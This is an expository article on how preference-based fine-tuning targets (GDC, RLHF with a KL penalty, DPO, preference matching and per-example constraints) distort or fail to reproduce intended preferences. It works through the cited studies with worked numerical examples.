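The results of Khalifa and colleagues give these ranges for their four experiments that combined a profession with a gender balance:

| Profession requested for every text | In the profession | Women, all texts | Women within the profession |
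|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 92.9% | 31.9% | 27% to 34% |
| Art | 88.6% | 36.6% | 28% to 41% |
| Business and politics | 82.4% | 37.7% | 24% to 46% |
| Science | 74.7% | 28.8% | 5% to 39% |

Even the upper limits are below 50%, so none of the four models can have met the request within its profession. The range widens as more texts fall outside the profession. If every text were about a scientist, the range would shrink to a single value, the overall share of women.

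Counting the combination directly removes the uncertainty and requires no additional texts. In Eikema and colleagues' counts, about 28% of the science model's scientists were women.

Even a perfectly trained model can meet separate targets without expressing the preference a user had in mind. Suppose half of a base model's biographies are about engineers. Women make up 10% of the engineers and 50% of the other people. A user requests 50% women and 50% engineers. The distribution closest to the base model that meets both targets has 25% women among the engineers and 75% among the others. It triples the odds of a woman in both groups, so the odds remain nine times higher among the others. A user who wants half of the engineers to be women has to add a feature for female engineers, with a target moment of 25% of all biographies.

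### Preferences for the wrong feature

Training can only favour the texts that the classifier labels as having the feature. A classifier's *sensitivity* is the proportion of texts with the feature that it labels correctly, and its *specificity* is the proportion of texts without the feature that it labels correctly. If t is the true share, then

measured share = sensitivity · t + (1 − specificity) · (1 − t).

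Solving for the true share gives

t = (measured share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 90%, a measured share of 50% women corresponds to a true share of 0.40 / 0.85, or about 47%. The same classifier would label at least 10% of any set of biographies as being about women, because it mislabels 10% of those about other people. The pronoun rule labeled only 7.4% of the base model's biographies as being about women, so its specificity there must be at least 92.6%, provided that it applies that label to a higher share of women's biographies than of other people's.

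The correction works only with error rates that apply to the fine-tuned model's texts. Error rates from the base model can be badly misleading, because the tilt raises the probability of every text that the classifier accepts, including those it accepts by mistake. Suppose 10% of a base model's biographies are truly about women and the classifier has the same sensitivity of 95% and specificity of 90%. It then accepts 18.5% of the biographies, of which only 51% are about women. The target with a measured share of 50% preserves the proportions within the accepted and rejected groups, so its true share is

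0.5 · 0.514 + 0.5 · 0.006 ≈ 26%.

Correcting with the original error rates would give 47%. Specificity has fallen from 90% to 67% in the tilted distribution because the texts that the classifier wrongly accepts have become more common. An evaluator should therefore have people label a sample of the fine-tuned model's texts.

### Preferences learned from people

In the experiments on biographies, somebody chose the preference. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers infer it from people's choices between pairs of responses. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to y₂ is

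exp(r(y₁)) / ( exp(r(y₁)) + exp(r(y₂)) ).

They fit a reward model r to the choices, then fine-tune the language model with this reward and a KL penalty of weight β. The target is again the base model's distribution multiplied by exp(r/β) and normalized.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li et al., 2024) argues that this target misrepresents people's preferences even if the reward model is perfect. For two responses, the target's odds are the base model's odds multiplied by the human preference odds to the power of 1/β. If 70% of people prefer apples to oranges and β = 1, the target's odds of choosing apples are the base model's odds multiplied by 7/3.

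| Base model's share for apples | Target's share for apples |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 80% | 90% |
| 1% | 2.3% |

The target matches people's preferences only if the base model gives the answers equal probability. In the last row, the view held by 70% of people almost disappears. Xiao and colleagues call such extreme cases *preference collapse*. Stopping training early can reduce the distortion, but the target itself stays distorted. Replacing the KL penalty with another f-divergence does not remove the distortion either, because the base model remains in the formula.

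A small β distorts preferences in a different way, by exaggerating them. With β = 0.1 and a base model that gives both options equal probability, a human preference of 51% for one option becomes 60%, and a preference of 70% becomes 99.98%.

### Matching people's preferences

Xiao and colleagues propose *preference matching*, which replaces the KL penalty with a reward for unpredictability. Training maximises

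E_π[ r(y) − ln π(y) ].

The average of −ln π(y) is the model's entropy, which is higher when its responses are more varied. The optimum is proportional to exp(r(y)), so the ratio of the model's probabilities for any two responses equals the odds that people prefer one to the other. This is the same as standard RLHF with β = 1 and a base model that gives every response the same probability. Xiao and colleagues derive the entropy term by solving a differential equation for the regularisers that lead to preference matching, and show that it is the only solution apart from terms that do not affect the optimum.

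Removing the base model also makes meaningless text more likely, because most sequences of tokens are meaningless and exp(r(y)) is positive for all of them. With OPT-1.3B, preference matching produced text with a perplexity of 2,344, compared with about 7 for standard RLHF. Xiao and colleagues therefore use a conditional version, which applies the entropy term where the base model's probability exceeds a threshold and a KL penalty elsewhere. They prove that this version still matches preferences among responses above the threshold.

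Their formula applies the threshold to whole responses. But the experiments used thresholds between 0.1 and 0.5, and a 100-token response almost never has a probability that high. The thresholds could only have made a difference if training applied them token by token, which the proof does not directly cover.

Xiao and colleagues tested the conditional version on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B with a public dataset of human comparisons. For each test prompt, they generated two responses and divided each one's probability by the sum of the two. They measured the KL divergence between the resulting preference probabilities and the reward model's. The table gives the result for the best of three thresholds.

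| Model | β | Standard RLHF | Preference matching | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | 1.53 | 1.33 | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.46 | 26% |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2.23 | 1.57 | 30% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | 1.16 | 0.68 | 41% |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.97 | 19% |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | 1.17 | 0.89 | 24% |

The abstract reports improvements of 29% to 41%, but these are the best results for each model, taken from different values of β. Preference matching helped in every row, though the remaining divergences are large. A model that always chose a response the reward model gave a probability of only 21% would have a divergence of 1.57 nats.

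The matched models also had lower entropy than the standard ones at every setting, although the method rewards entropy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold concentrates the model on responses that the base model already favours. Response length may also contribute. The entropy figures are around 1 nat, which only makes sense per token. With Llama-2-7B at β = 1, the best matched model averaged 0.79 nats per token over 254 tokens, and the standard model averaged 1.05 over 108. The matched model's tokens were more predictable on average, but the total entropy of its responses was probably higher because they were longer.

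Comparing the probabilities of two exact responses is a questionable way to measure a preference. A model might recommend coffee half of the time, always in the same sentence, and tea half of the time, in 100 equally likely sentences. It recommends both drinks equally often, yet the coffee sentence is 100 times as probable as any single tea sentence. Preference matching has a related problem. If all 101 sentences have the same reward, the matched model recommends tea 99% of the time because more of the sentences recommend it. The base model's strong leanings between pairs of responses in the experiments may also largely reflect wording and length. Xiao and colleagues consider length a likely cause, since a response's probability falls with each added token. Classifying responses by opinion and setting a target share for each opinion, as in GDC, avoids this problem.

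Pairwise comparisons may also not be enough to determine what the model should prefer. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that, when users differ, comparisons without information about who made them cannot establish which response has the highest average reward. Suppose 60% of users prefer tea with a reward difference of 2, and 40% prefer coffee with a difference of 6. Under the Bradley–Terry model, tea wins about 53% of comparisons, although coffee has the higher average reward. A population in which everyone slightly prefers tea could produce the same result.

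### Ideal and achieved rankings

A less demanding test asks only whether the model gives the preferred response in each pair a higher probability than the other. The proportion of pairs that pass is the model's *ranking accuracy*. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, calculated what it would be if training reached its target exactly. If a share v of raters prefers response y₁ to y₂, the target satisfies

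π(y₁) / π(y₂) = ( a(y₁) / a(y₂) ) · ( v / (1 − v) )^(1/β).

Even the target can rank a pair incorrectly if the base model favours the wrong response strongly enough. If 80% of raters prefer one response and β = 0.1, the tilt adds 13.9 nats to the log-ratio in its favour. This corrects a base model that favours the other response by 10 nats, but not one that favours it by 20.

Chen and colleagues compared this ideal with the accuracy of four publicly available models on AlpacaFarm, a dataset with several human ratings per pair. Since the ideal depends on β, the table gives its median over a range of β values. The last two columns use each response's log-probability divided by the response's length.

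| Model | Achieved | Ideal | Achieved, per token | Ideal, per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gaps range from 19 to 59 percentage points. Accuracies below 50% are partly due to length, since people tend to prefer longer responses, which have lower probabilities. But even when responses are compared by probability per token, the models ranked only slightly more than half of the pairs correctly.

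The ideal assumes perfect training on the true preferences for the test pairs, but developers trained these models on other data, so some of the gap may reflect differences between datasets. However, Chen and colleagues also report low ranking accuracy on training data, which such differences cannot explain.

Chen and colleagues attribute the problem mainly to the loss in *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the base model. Suppose the base model gives the preferred response a tenth of the other's probability, and training raises this to a half. With β = 0.1, the loss for the pair falls from 0.69 to 0.62, although the preferred response is still less probable. If the base model favoured the other response by 20 nats,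 the ranking would only change once the loss fell to 0.13. Chen and colleagues found that DPO rarely reverses an incorrect ranking in practice.

Their results do not contradict those of Xiao and colleagues, because a target can rank responses correctly and still exaggerate the majority's preference. A small β makes both the correct ranking and the exaggeration more likely. For example, suppose the base model gives two responses equal probability and 80% of raters prefer one of them. With β = 0.1, the target ranks the two correctly but makes the preferred response about a million times as probable as the other.

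Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure how good a model's responses are, as Chen and colleagues emphasise. They compared it with the *win rate*, which is how often raters prefer the model's responses to another model's. The two rose together while the model was close to the base model, but moved in opposite directions once it was far from it.

### Does diversity loss come from the target or from training?

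Fine-tuning often makes a model's responses less varied, and researchers disagree about whether the target distribution is itself less varied. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to maximising average reward. According to the paper, a KL penalty only opposes the resulting pressure towards a few outcomes and needs careful tuning to prevent collapse. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025), a paper on the KL penalty in language-model training, cites work by GX-Chen and colleagues titled "KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse".

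To prevent mode collapse, *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that rare outcomes are rewarded more. If each update treats the scaled reward as fixed, this is the DPG update with the original reward in place of P, so it moves the model towards giving each outcome a probability proportional to that reward. A KL penalty is then no longer needed to prevent collapse and only moves the result closer to the base model.

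A model trained with a KL penalty can still collapse onto a few responses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) argues that the penalty prevents this, because the optimum gives a positive probability to every response that the base model can produce. But that probability can be negligible. Suppose the base model produces two responses with equal probability, their rewards differ by 1, and the penalty's coefficient β is 0.1. The optimum then gives the worse response a probability of 0.0045%, so it would probably not appear in 10,000 samples.

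The "very positive" experiment by Khalifa and colleagues gives stronger evidence that training can be responsible. Two sentences made up almost 80% of PPO's samples. Every very positive text had the same reward, so for any β the target multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and keeps their relative proportions the same as in GPT-2. The target could therefore explain the repetition only if these two sentences made up about 80% of the very positive texts that GPT-2 writes without fine-tuning. The GDC model, trained towards the same proportions among very positive texts, showed no such repetition in the published examples, each of which occurred once in 10,000 samples. Go and colleagues also found that models trained towards the same target differed in diversity depending on the divergence they minimised, which the target alone cannot explain.

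With graded rewards, the target itself can remove most of the variety. Suppose rewards under the base model follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The target is then 0.5 nats from the base model at β = 1 and 50 nats from it at β = 0.1. The effect would be smaller with real reward models because their range is limited, but lowering β still concentrates the target on the highest-scoring responses.

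Either explanation can therefore be correct, depending on the reward and β. Where rejection sampling is feasible, one could distinguish them by comparing the trained model's samples with exact samples from the target. If the exact samples are just as repetitive, better training would not reduce the repetition.

### Moving probabilities without changing the ranking

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026) tested in *Every Sample Counts* whether closer control of training improves the preferences a model expresses. They use "pointwise constraint" to mean a requirement on each training example, such as a minimum probability for its preferred response, whereas in GDC it means a requirement on each generated text. Their method minimises the average KL divergence from a reference model while giving each example its own penalty weight, which grows as long as the model violates that example's constraint.

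A constraint on the average allows a few examples to violate it badly. In one task, models had to decide whether to use a software tool, ask the user for missing information or explain that they could not answer. Among the worst 5% of test examples, the average violation was 18 with a constraint on the average and 9.4 with a separate constraint for each example. Training with separate constraints also improved some decisions, although overall accuracy barely changed. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct chose the right behaviour in 79.5% of cases, compared with 79.1% after training with SimPO, a preference loss that uses per-token probabilities and no base model. Its F1 score for follow-up questions, which combines precision and recall, was 77.2%, compared with 72.3% for SimPO. It answered directly when it should not have in 0.2% of cases, compared with 3.4% for SimPO.

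SimPO, like DPO, rewards a larger margin between the preferred and rejected responses. In this task, SimPO widened the margin but made both responses less probable. Hounie and colleagues' method constrained each response separately, which kept the probability of the preferred response high.

Better control of the probabilities did not always improve the rankings. On Intel Orca, a dataset of preference pairs, Llama-2-7B ranked 5% more training pairs correctly with the constraints than with SimPO. On test pairs, both methods ranked the same number correctly, even though the constraints had changed the probabilities there too. A pair's ranking changes only if its log-ratio crosses zero, so moving the log-ratio from −5 to −1, or from 2 to 5, changes only the strength of the preference.

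In another experiment, Hounie and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for reducing harmful responses. The constraints shifted the probabilities of unsafe responses on the training examples but barely changed them on the test examples. For their main safety experiment, the team switched to prompts from another dataset, BeaverTails, and kept only those that more than two annotators had labelled unanimously. The model trained on these prompts refused 99.8% of the harmful prompts held out for testing.
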